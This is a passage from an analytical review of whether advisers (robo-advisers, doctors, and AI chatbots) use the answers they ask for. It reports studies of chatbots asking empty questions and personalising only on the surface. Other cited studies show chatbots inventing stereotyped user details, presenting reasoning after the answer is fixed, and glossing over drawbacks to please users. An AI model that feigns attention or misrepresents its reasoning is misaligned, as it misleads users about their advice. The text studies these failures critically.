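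Cautious people may seek out cautious advisers, and the adviser's constant would then partly reflect unrecorded traits of the clients. Foerster and colleagues dealt with this by giving each client a constant as well, which let them compare the same client's portfolios under different advisers. The adviser still made a difference. The mix of assets in an adviser's own portfolio also predicted the client's mix well, even after accounting for the client's traits, which suggests that many advisers recommended what they would buy for themselves.

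But account records can't show what happened in the conversation. An adviser may have asked about risk and disregarded the answer, or never asked and left it to a form. Some clients may also have turned down tailored advice. Scherer and Lehner cite more direct evidence from Mullainathan and colleagues (2012), who found that advisers sometimes ignored clients' stated preferences. We have to look to medicine for a method that counts asking and using the answers separately.

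### How doctors' questions are coded

The physician Saul Weiner and his colleagues analyse recordings of medical visits using a method called Content Coding for Contextualization of Care, or 4C. An example from the Veterans Affairs health system, which serves former American soldiers, illustrates the four things coders listen for.

1. A warning sign that something in the patient's life may be getting in the way of treatment. A patient with diabetes had a long-term blood-sugar reading that had risen from 7.2 to 9.1.
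2. A probing question about the sign. The doctor asked the patient why it had risen.
3. A contextual factor, meaning a circumstance that explains the sign. Someone had twice stolen the patient's medication from the entryway of their apartment.
4. A care plan that addresses the circumstance. The doctor had the medication sent to the clinic's pharmacy, and four months later the reading was 7.4.

A clinician can fail both to ask for information and to use what a patient volunteers. Another patient's reading had gone from 6.8 to 8.3, and the clinician didn't ask why. The patient mentioned anyway that a knee injury had stopped him playing basketball. The clinician examined the knee and prescribed painkillers, but didn't discuss ways to exercise without straining it. Five months later the reading was 8.7.

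Weiner's group uses the term "contextual error" for a plan that is wrong for the patient's circumstances. A typical example is raising the dose of a drug the patient can't afford. Medical records rarely show such errors, because a higher dose looks like a reasonable response to a bad reading and the doctor never learned that the patient couldn't afford the drug.

Researchers can catch doctors who ask questions without using the answers by sending in actors as patients. Weiner and colleagues did this in a multicentre study of contextual errors published in 2010. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* explains that because the actors follow a script, researchers can compare how different doctors respond to the same case. This is about as close as anyone can get to filling in a doctor's questionnaire repeatedly. Across 400 such visits, internists who overlooked clues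 about the patient's circumstances were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

Other studies recorded real patients. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) covers 4,496 visits at six Veterans Affairs medical centres, where 666 clinicians received regular feedback on the recordings. In *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), patients in Chicago filled in a questionnaire about their circumstances before 452 visits. In a randomly chosen part of these visits, the clinician's screen showed a summary of the answers and warning signs from the medical record. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* (Salehi, Schwartz and Weiner,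 2026) analyses 51 visits to paediatric residents, who are doctors training as specialists in children's medicine.

| Visits | Warning signs that the clinician asked about | Relevant circumstances that the plan addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 3,768 of 6,860 (55%) | 2,120 of 2,985 (71%) |
| Chicago, no summary on screen | 271 of 540 (50%) | 255 of 509 (50%) |
| Chicago, summary on screen | 215 of 362 (59%) | 221 of 383 (58%) |
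| Paediatric residents | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

### Doctors more often fail to ask

In the Veterans Affairs recordings, clinicians didn't ask about 45% of the warning signs. Once a relevant circumstance had come up, they left it out of the plan 29% of the time. Feedback improved both slightly, including a rise from 67% to 72% in the share of circumstances that plans addressed.

These shares include circumstances that patients brought up unprompted, so they don't measure what happens after a doctor asks. The Chicago trial separated the two. The odds that a plan addressed a circumstance were about 62 times higher if the clinician had uncovered it by asking, and about nine times higher if the patient had volunteered it. The first estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 22 to 173. For a circumstance that otherwise had a 20% chance of affecting the plan, odds 62 times higher would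 mean a chance of about 94%.

So when one of these doctors asked about a patient's life, the answer very probably affected the plan. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to ask, so asking may not be what caused them to adapt the plan. Attentive doctors may be more likely both to ask and to act, and doctors may ask mainly when they have a remedy in mind. Under any of these explanations, though, the question gives the patient good evidence that the doctor will use the answer.

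Ticking a circumstance on the questionnaire, however, had no detectable effect on whether the plan addressed it. Weiner and colleagues take this, along with earlier work, as a sign that clinicians pay less attention to written information than to what patients tell them. But in visits without a summary on screen, clinicians never saw the questionnaire, so they could not use it. When the screen displayed a warning sign, clinicians were more likely to ask about it and to address the circumstance behind it. At least part of the problem, then, is getting the answers to the doctor. This fits Feldman and March's observation that the people who collect information are often not those who use it.

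The residents did worse on both counts. They asked about only six of 50 warning signs, and their questions revealed four circumstances. Only one led to a change in the plan. In that case, a parent was scared of caring for a recent circumcision, and the resident went over how to apply the cream. Another parent, when asked, explained that the family had missed appointments because it had moved, but the resident did nothing about it. A third parent didn't know that an ultrasound should come before the specialist's appointment, and a fourth was worried about a vaccine's side effects. The residents made no plan to address either. Four cases from a handful of volunteers at one programme can't establish how common this is, but they show that a doctor can ask a good question without using the answer.

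Nearly all the residents' recordings were secret, which may have affected the results. Salehi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which doctors in training asked actors about obstacles to treatment when they knew they were being watched, but failed to ask real patients when they didn't know. In the Veterans Affairs programme, by contrast, clinicians asked roughly as often whether the patient revealed the recorder or kept it hidden. But they already knew that some patients were recording visits, so they may have suspected a recorder even when they couldn't see one.

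Using the answers appears to help patients, though the evidence is mixed. In the Veterans Affairs programme, 73% of warning signs had improved after four to six months when the plan addressed the patient's circumstances, compared with 46% when it did not. But doctors chose which plans to adapt, and may have adapted the easier ones. In the randomised comparison in Chicago, the on-screen summary led to more adapted plans, but 43% of warning signs improved with it and 49% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adapted plans were also linked to improvement in this trial, so there may have been too few extra ones to change the overall result.

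### Innocent reasons for not using an answer

Firms sometimes ask questions because the law requires it. European rules oblige investment firms to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, and from January 2010 German law also required financial advisers to keep written minutes of their sessions. A firm may ask a question only to have the answer on record. It may also ask to catch contradictions, such as a beginner who claims a strong appetite for risk, in which case the answer would change the advice for only a few clients. Legal duties can also lead firms to rely more on an answer. Experience was the most important answer at three of the sixteen German robo-advisers, even though Scherer and Lehner find no basis in portfolio theory for giving it any weight. They suspect that those firms were trying to satisfy the regulator.

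Other answers have a practical use outside the recommendation. All sixteen services asked how much the client wanted to invest, which a firm has to know to invest the money. Under a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the best share of risky assets is the same for €5,000 as for €500,000. Asking for the amount but recommending the same mix for any amount is therefore consistent with the theory.

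Doctors may leave an answer unused because they have nothing to offer. A few minutes of explanation can help a patient who misunderstands an inhaler, but a patient without transport needs help that only some clinics can give. The doctor may also have taken the answer as a wish to respect. Many of the medical specialists interviewed in *On paper it was a surgical success* struggled to distinguish a patient's preferences from the patient's circumstances. A resident who heard that a parent feared a vaccine's side effects may have considered the matter closed, though the parent might have welcomed more information.

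Each of the Canadian advisers tended to give similar portfolios to different clients, while different advisers favoured different portfolios. This makes it hard to defend their uniform advice on the grounds that one portfolio suits nearly everyone, because good advisers should then have converged on it. Their average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees.

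## Do language models use what they are told?

Researchers could test a language model for ritual questions as Scherer and Lehner tested robo-advisers, by varying the answers and comparing the recommendations. No published study appears to have done this with current chatbots and counted how often they ask a question and then ignore the answer. The closest experiments measure how often models ask questions, how good their replies are afterwards, and what they do with facts about the user.

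### How training could produce empty questions

When a chatbot asks how long a user will stay in the area, it has not yet written its recommendation. The user's answer is only one influence on what it then writes, along with the rest of the conversation and general patterns from training, such as how often people praise home ownership.

Training can also reward asking a question separately from using the answer. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the company adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. Someone rating a single reply can reward a sensible question without seeing what follows. Even someone rating a whole conversation, in which the chatbot recommends buying a home to a user staying ten years, can't see what it would have recommended to a user staying two.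 Over many conversations, ratings could still penalise a chatbot that tells everyone to buy, because some users will be staying only two years. But the raters have to recognise that the advice doesn't suit those users, and raters who know little about housing may miss this, just as a novice user might.

Grading rubrics can reward a model for asking a question without testing whether it uses the answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 conversations about health and scores their replies against criteria that doctors wrote. Some criteria give points for asking about missing context. The model writes only one reply, to the last message in each conversation, so nobody answers its questions. HealthBench is a test, but a company that used similar scores as training rewards would reward a model for asking questions even if it later ignored the answers.

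One experiment supports the idea that a model can learn to ask clarifying questions without learning equally well to answer correctly afterwards. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to imitate example conversations about companies' financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a query was ambiguous. Afterwards, Llama asked in 68% of those cases and Qwen in 71%. But when they asked, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%.

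Ignored answers may explain only some of these errors. GPT-4o played the user and supplied the missing detail only if the question matched the one in the dataset. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant", which left the model being tested without the missing detail. A model could also use the right year but get the arithmetic wrong.

Ratings or rubrics may have taught commercial chatbots to ask empty questions, but this is an inference, because companies rarely publish their training rewards in enough detail to check.

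### Do the answers improve the reply?

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. Language models played users with different preferences about explanations, such as how much jargon to use or whether to offer reassurance. Each model replied once knowing nothing about the user, once after up to five turns in which it could ask questions, and once with the full list of preferences. The score compares how well these replies suited the user:

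score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic reply) / (fit with full list − fit of generic reply).

A model that asked questions and then wrote its generic reply would score 0. Of the 210 pairings of model and problem set, 61 scored below 0, so the generic reply would have suited users better. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored −50.4 on a set of logic problems. The other 149 scores were positive, and o4-mini scored above 0 on all ten sets. But the highest score was 40.3, so asking questions never recovered even half of the improvement that the full list made possible.

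Ignoring the user's answers would not make a reply worse than the generic one, so the negative scores must have another cause. Li and colleagues suggest that the models over-corrected, changing things that already suited the user. They also blame too few questions, since the models asked only about 1.5 on average and more questions tended to go with better scores. But when they fixed the number at two, four or eight, extra questions helped with social problems and hurt with mathematics and science. Having preferences to satisfy also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking.

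All of these preferences concern how to explain something. A model that adjusts its jargon to each user might still give them all the same advice, such as to buy a house.

A question can also fail because the user has no answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of someone buying their first hiking boots. The buyer can state a budget but has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects what ground the boots can handle. Saracay and colleagues sort preferences into three kinds, adapting the classification of goods to which Darby and Karni added credence goods. People can state some preferences when asked, recognise others only when they see examples, and form the rest only after an explanation.

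In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. The examples they asked for led them to state a preference in 85% of cases, and the explanations did so in 75%.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test with simulated shoppers of this kind. An AI agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3% accurate when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. After a conversation, the shopper picked the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested got above 56% for clothes, films or books.

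The 94.3% figure shows that the model could use preferences once it had them. The problems were that the conversations left shoppers unaware of features that mattered, and the recommendations omitted or misdescribed those features. More questions might not have helped, because GPT-5.2 already asked a median of nine. A shopper who has never heard of lug depth needs to have it explained before they can usefully answer a question about it.

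### Facts that arrive late

Users often reveal their circumstances a few at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, the model had to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asked when Jay would be ready for his snowball fight, then revealed at most one fact per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces.

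Laban and colleagues found that models guess at missing details, answer too soon and then rely on their early answer when new facts come in. Performance averaged 30.9% when a model first attempted an answer early in the conversation and 64.4% when it first did so late. The models determined when to answer, so differences between the problems may explain part of that gap. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides firmer evidence from an intervention. Deleting a model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages restored some of the lost performance on mathematics problems.

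A chatbot could make this mistake while looking attentive. It might recommend buying a home, ask in the same message how long the user plans to stay, and still recommend buying when the user says two years.

The problem has persisted in some later models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that systems that look up documents before answering still become less accurate when a question is spread over several messages. Some retrieved the evidence they needed but didn't use it, though at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and a Claude Haiku model's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these drops don't prove that the models lost track of earlier information.

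In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a user's history, GPT-5 was much steadier, scoring 94% for retention as the state of the conversation changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74%, and most of the open models tested did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both date from 2025, so these results don't show how well the newest chatbots handle late information.

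### Mentioning a detail without using it

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied how models use facts about real users. Human annotators picked out the facts relevant to each request. Five models then wrote replies using those facts, and the annotators rated 54.6% of these personalised replies as no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the generic replies on average, while the open models Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 did worse. The annotators were not the users, so they may have missed benefits that only the users would notice.

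Zhang and colleagues describe a failure they call mechanical attribute invocation, in which a reply opens with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning" but the rest of its content barely changes. This is a form of cosmetic personalisation. Annotators scored replies with such mentions only 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale than replies without them.

As judges, several open models gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned the user's details, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored such replies 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned users' details more often in their own replies also tended to reward mentions more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models.

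This result matters for the training account because companies can use AI judges in place of human raters. Training on a judge that favours mentions would reward a chatbot for repeating "ten years" back to the user. But Zhang and colleagues measured only how the models judged replies and didn't train a chatbot on those judgements.

Models also mention personal details when the question calls for no tailoring. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models user profiles along with factual questions. When asked what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly and then likened GDP to crime statistics, because the user was a retired police officer. Wang and colleagues call this pattern superficial attribute injection, in which the model adds a personal detail but the substance of the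 answer stays much the same.

Unnecessary personal references are fairly easy to remove. Wang and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning there were none. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6 when it had both a profile and notes from past conversations, and 91 when it was also told to consider first whether the personal information was necessary.

Some personal details in a reply may not come from the user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set the models six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model classified every claim about the person, and a human annotator agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence. On average, 41.6% of the claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing, with rates for individual models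 from 35% to 49%.

Those percentages probably overstate what happens in ordinary advice, because three facts leave a lot to guess and some of the tasks encourage guessing. The average rate was 59% for imaginative tasks such as describing an apartment and 27% for more concrete ones such as choosing a gift. Still, a model that lacks a fact can ask for it or make it up, and users can correct an invented detail only if the reply mentions it. If a chatbot wrongly assumes a long stay, the user can correct it after reading "since you're settling down here", but not if the reply just recommends buying a home.

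### Details that change the advice unseen

Wang and colleagues also found that user profiles strongly affected advice. They had models answer open-ended requests, such as how to earn extra income, for 50 invented people. They pooled the options from all the replies and used a language model to identify which would be useful to each person. Human annotators agreed with its selections 84% of the time. The table shows the share of these useful options that the replies included, next to the scores for avoiding unnecessary references on factual questions.

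| Model | Avoids unnecessary references, with profile (0–100) | Useful options included, no profile | Useful options included, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 86.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 87.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 86.2% | 40.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 83.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 71.3% | 37.0% |

GPT-5.4 made few unnecessary references to the profile when answering factual questions, but when it gave advice, the profile reduced its coverage of useful options from 87% to 34%. Claude Haiku 4.5 made far more unnecessary references, yet its coverage fell by a similar amount. How often a model mentions a user's details therefore seems a poor guide to how much those details affect its advice, although the comparison is loose because the two measures come from different kinds of question.

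Someone asking for advice may prefer five good options to twenty, but these shorter lists left out options that the researchers' method had marked as useful to that person, and the omissions followed stereotypes. On the question about extra income, the models steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital jobs, steered women towards selling crafts, and gave people in poor health fewer suggestions of better-paid work such as consulting.

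Stated opinions can have an even stronger effect. Some profiles included a preference about philosophy, such as liking one school and disliking another, and the user then asked the model to assess a philosopher. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite slant.

Models can depend heavily on what they are told about a user. In these experiments they often did so even when it made the reply worse, like the adviser in the rent-or-buy example who uses the answer backwards. The profiles also came with the request, and the models had not asked for them, so the results can't show how models would use answers to their own questions.

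### When the answer comes before the reasoning

An adviser may settle on a recommendation before appearing to weigh the user's answer. Something similar happens in the reasoning text that some models write before they reply. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied it in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, as they worked through multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to identify the final answer in three ways:

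- They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- They gave the text so far to another model, which reported whether it had reached an answer.

If the probe can identify the model's answer long before a reader of the text can, the answer is in effect already fixed while the text still presents the question as open.

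Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A value near 0 means that the two improved at about the same rate, as they should if the model is using the reasoning to reach its answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

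Much of the displayed reasoning on easy questions came after the answer was settled, but on hard questions it tracked real changes in the answer, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected large shifts.

These findings concern reasoning text on exam questions, not advice, and no user supplied information along the way. But the second method would be easy to adapt to advice. A researcher could stop a housing conversation just before the user says how long they will stay, make the chatbot recommend something, and check whether any answer would change the recommendation. If the pattern carries over, users' answers would be most likely to make no difference on questions where the model already has a strong default.

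### Many models seldom ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous (for example, "Who was the president?" with no year). When asked to classify the questions, most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply asked the same questions, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

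The classification scores overstate how well the models detected ambiguity, because many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. But the low rate of clarifying questions doesn't depend on those scores.

Su and Cardie suggest that training discouraged these models from showing uncertainty because it rewarded answers that raters found helpful. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, training on ratings mostly kept these models from asking questions, though it could also lead models to ask empty ones.

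All ten models are old by 2026 standards, and trivia questions give a chatbot less reason to ask about the user than requests for advice do. GPT-5.2 typically asked shoppers nine questions, which suggests that newer models can ask many questions when the task clearly depends on the user's tastes. In the sweater study, though, nobody could answer every question without help.

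## Can lay users tell when their answers were ignored?

A user who tells a chatbot they will stay for two years, and is then advised to buy a home, has good reason to suspect that it ignored their answer. But they would have to know that two years is usually too short to make buying worthwhile. The sceptical argument assumes that such users usually don't notice. Testing this requires an adviser that interviews everyone but uses the answers for only some of them. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) built an adviser of this kind that discusses shares.

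### An interview that never reached the advice

Takayanagi and colleagues compared a personalised adviser with an ordinary one. They recruited 32 people at a university, 29 of whom gave valid data. Each participant read a 150-to-200-word story about an invented investor and then played that person. One of the three investors was cautious and wanted stable returns, well-established companies and regular dividends.

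1. The adviser, a chatbot running on the small model Llama-3.1 8B, interviewed the participant until it judged that it had covered the investor's preferences. This typically took about five minutes.
2. A language model condensed the answers into a short profile.
3. The participant discussed four companies with the adviser, one at a time. Both versions of the adviser had the same facts about each company, but only the personalised version had the profile.
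4. The participant ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them, and rated the adviser on seven statements from 1 to 7.

Everyone then repeated all four steps with the other version and a newly assigned investor. The order of the two versions was random. Participants therefore did the interview both times, but the ordinary adviser received their answers only if they repeated them in the later conversations.

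A financial expert had scored each company from 0 to 3 according to how many of the investor's three main preferences it met. The researchers compared the expert's ranking with the participant's using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where d is the difference between a company's positions in the two rankings and n is the number of companies. With four companies and no ties, this comes to 1 − Σd²/10. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and ranking at random scores 0 on average. Swapping two neighbouring companies in an otherwise perfect ranking costs 0.2.

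The table gives the averages, along with those from another group of participants who compared two personalised advisers with different personalities.

| Adviser | Agreement with the expert | "The advisor understands my needs" | Willing to use it for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no profile | 0.110 | 5.759 | 5.310 |
| Personalised | 0.310 | 5.724 | 5.483 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.122 | 5.500 | 5.462 |
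| Personalised, conscientious | 0.260 | 5.500 | 4.885 |

When the adviser had their profile, participants' rankings came closer to the expert's, by about as much as correcting the order of one neighbouring pair. But they felt no better understood, and rated the ordinary adviser, which had no access to their answers, slightly higher for understanding their needs. The difference was one point in total across all 29 people and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.838).

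The profile was also sometimes wrong. When the interview captured more than half of the investor's preferences, agreement with the expert rose to 0.481, significantly higher than with the ordinary adviser. When it captured half or fewer, agreement fell to −0.228, so participants tended to prefer the less suitable companies. Even when the interview succeeded, the ratings for understanding barely differed, at 5.905 for the personalised adviser and 5.762 for the ordinary one (p = 0.751).

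Only one of the seven ratings differed clearly between the two versions. Participants thought the personalised adviser was better at providing the financial knowledge they needed (5.966 against 5.517, p = 0.026). They may have sensed that its replies were more relevant and attributed this to knowledge. With seven comparisons, though, one such result could also be due to chance.

### What 29 people can establish

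The experiment found no difference, but a small one could still exist. If the gap between a participant's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 0.4 points either way, so a real advantage of a third of a point for the personalised adviser could have gone undetected.

Users may also have had little to notice. The overall rise from 0.110 to 0.310 was not statistically significant, and 0.310 is still weak agreement. The model was small even by the standards of late 2024, when the study took place, and a stronger one might have used the profile more visibly. The successful interviews are better evidence because the advice there did make a sizeable difference, but they involve even fewer people.

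The figure for failed interviews is even less reliable. The averages imply that about three-quarters of the interviews succeeded, so the −0.228 comes from about seven participants. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser with an inaccurate profile of the user steers people towards the wrong shares. That may be right, but participants were not randomly assigned to successful or failed interviews. Some confused growth stocks with value stocks during the interview, and the same confusion could have made their rankings worse whatever the adviser told them. Failures were also concentrated in one of the three fictional investors, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies, and shares may have been harder to rank for that investor.

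Role-playing could bias the result in either direction. People choosing investments for an invented character have little reason to scrutinise the advice, but these participants had just read a description of what the character wanted, and most real investors have no such description of their own goals.

Participants gave ratings of over 5.7 out of 7 to an adviser that had no information about them. The experiment also had no version without an interview, so it cannot show whether the interview produced these high ratings. Fluent replies or politeness could have produced them too.

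Participants did respond to the adviser's manner. In the comparison of personalities, they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (p = 0.005). Their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the extroverted adviser, though that difference may be due to chance. Participants whose interviews had succeeded with both advisers also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted one. It used more positive language and tended to gloss over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one sounded less certain and gave a more balanced account. Nothing in the ratings suggests that participants preferred the adviser that helped them more.

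### Personalisation that exists only in the telling

Perceived personalisation is the user's impression that advice was made for them, whether or not it was. Experiments on web messages separated this impression from actual personalisation years before today's chatbots. Some readers mistook generic messages for personalised ones or the reverse, and a message's appeal depended on whether they believed it was personalised.

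Medical researchers can run a starker test by giving people a treatment that does nothing and telling them it is tailored to them alone. Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*. They told healthy volunteers that a defunct electrical stimulator, covered in dials, switches and flashing lights, relieved pain. A hidden device sent a barely perceptible current through electrodes on the volunteer's arm, too weak and brief to have any therapeutic effect.

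All the volunteers gave a saliva sample for a supposed genetic test and wore electrodes on their fingers while an experimenter pretended to record their skin response. The experimenter gave half of them invented results and turned the machine's dials to match while these volunteers watched. The others heard that the tests had checked whether they could take part, and that the machine was effective in general. They received about as much explanation as the first group, but it was about the painkillers that hospitals use.

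An assistant then applied painful heat to each volunteer's forearm, with the machine on half the time. The assistant did not know which story the volunteer had heard. At first the researchers secretly lowered the heat whenever the machine was on, so that it seemed to work. They then kept the heat constant and measured how much less pain volunteers reported with the machine on.

Volunteers who believed the machine was personalised reported more relief. In the main experiment of 85 people, the standardised effect was 0.20 (plausible range 0.04 to 0.36). The effect in a pilot with 17 people was in the same direction, but its range included zero. The journal's editor cautioned that the effects were relatively small and the outcomes subjective.

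The difference came from the story about what the personal information was for, together with the show of adjusting the dials. Handing over the information can't explain it, because both groups took the tests. The closest equivalent to the story and the show in a chatbot's reply is a phrase such as "based on what you've told me".

Pain is a special case, though, because believing in a treatment can itself reduce pain. Believing that a recommendation to buy a home was made for you doesn't lower the fees, so in financial advice the same effect could raise satisfaction without improving the outcome.

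Researchers have also looked for placebo effects in written advice. *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (2005) describes what it calls a placebo tailoring experiment, intended to replicate and extend earlier work on stop-smoking messages. That work suggested that tailored messages work partly because of how much personal content they contain and how much readers expect from tailoring. If so, a trial in which tailored messages outperform generic ones doesn't establish that the tailoring itself was any good.

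### Five days with a chatbot

The best evidence that people can notice personalisation comes from a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

Before the study, everyone filled in a survey, which took a median of 26 minutes, about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events. One randomly chosen group then talked to a chatbot that had a summary of their survey answers. Another group's chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations instead. The control group's chatbot had neither and started afresh each day.

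At the end, participants rated four statements about personalisation, such as whether the chatbot seemed to know them well and whether its responses were generic. On a seven-point scale, the chatbot with the survey answers scored 0.94 points higher than the control (0.79 standard deviations), and the one with conversation summaries scored 0.80 points higher (0.67 standard deviations). Both effects are fairly large. Both personalised chatbots had instructions to use details subtly and not to keep announcing the information they had, so participants were probably reacting to more than seeing their own words repeated.

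This is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that lay people cannot tell when their answers were ignored. But it is a difference between groups, and a user has to judge a single chatbot with nothing to compare it to. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the survey group would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

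The control group also had no reason to expect personalisation, because Akbulut and colleagues had presented the survey as an eligibility check, much as Sandra and colleagues did with the tests in their comparison group. With a ritual question, the user believes that the answer will count. If the control group had been told that the survey would shape the chatbot's advice, some of them might have thought the same replies were tailored. In the experiment with shares, the interview was openly about the investor's preferences, and there the difference in ratings disappeared. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

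Noticing personalisation did not make people think better of the advice. Participants rated all three chatbots about equally for competence, usefulness and appropriateness. After the first day, those with personalised chatbots were less inclined to act on the advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points out of 7. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too early puts people off. But the chatbot that relied on past conversations had none to use that day, so the wording of its instructions may be the cause.

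Participants may have been able to tell that a reply was about them but not whether it was any better. Or the reply may have been no better, in which case their ratings were right. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no experts graded the advice.

### Clients who paid for retirement advice

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a regulator, has made that comparison between clients' opinions and experts' grades for human advisers and people with their own money at stake. Its 2011 "shadow shopping" exercise, published as *REP 279 Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), collected 64 examples of retirement advice given to real clients who had sought the advice and found their advisers themselves. According to the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012), the clients paid for the advice themselves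 and received only a token incentive for taking part.

ASIC graded each piece of advice against benchmarks it had developed with a panel of 12 people, mostly from the industry. It rated 39% of the examples poor, 58% adequate and 3% (two cases) good. Clients rated their advisers and the advice highly even when the advice was poor. InvestSMART reported that about 81% said they trusted the advice "a lot".

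If all 64 clients answered the question about trust, about 52 of them trusted their advice a lot, while about 25 received poor advice. At least 13 clients, or around half of those who received poor advice, must therefore have trusted it a lot. The true number could be much higher.

A poor grade does not always mean that an adviser ignored what the client said. In the advice that ASIC marked down, common faults included not fully investigating the client's circumstances, which is a failure to ask, and making recommendations that did not meet the client's needs, which is closer to a failure to use the answers. Other common faults were bad reasons for switching products and poor written communication. The clients were also not a cross-section of the public because, as ASIC commissioner Peter Kell pointed out, people who thoroughly understand personal finance are less likely to need a planner.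 That is useful here because it makes the clients more like the novices this section is about.

In *ASIC's financial adviser work for 2012–13*, Kell (2012) told an audience of advisers that some clients who received better advice had rated it lower than other clients rated poor advice. The better advisers had explained to clients that some of their goals were unrealistic and that they needed to save more, control their debts or work longer. Using a client's answers can mean delivering bad news, for example about debts, that an adviser who ignored those answers would not raise.

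Kell did not say how many clients this involved, but it can't have been many, because there were so few examples of good advice. Still, Kell's account gives a reason to doubt that satisfaction scores would reveal an adviser who ignores clients' answers, even if researchers collected far more scores.

### What a novice might still notice

Lay users can tell without any expertise that some of their answers were ignored. They could notice when a chatbot misstates how long they plan to stay, repeats a question they have already answered, or suggests a deposit larger than the savings they just mentioned.

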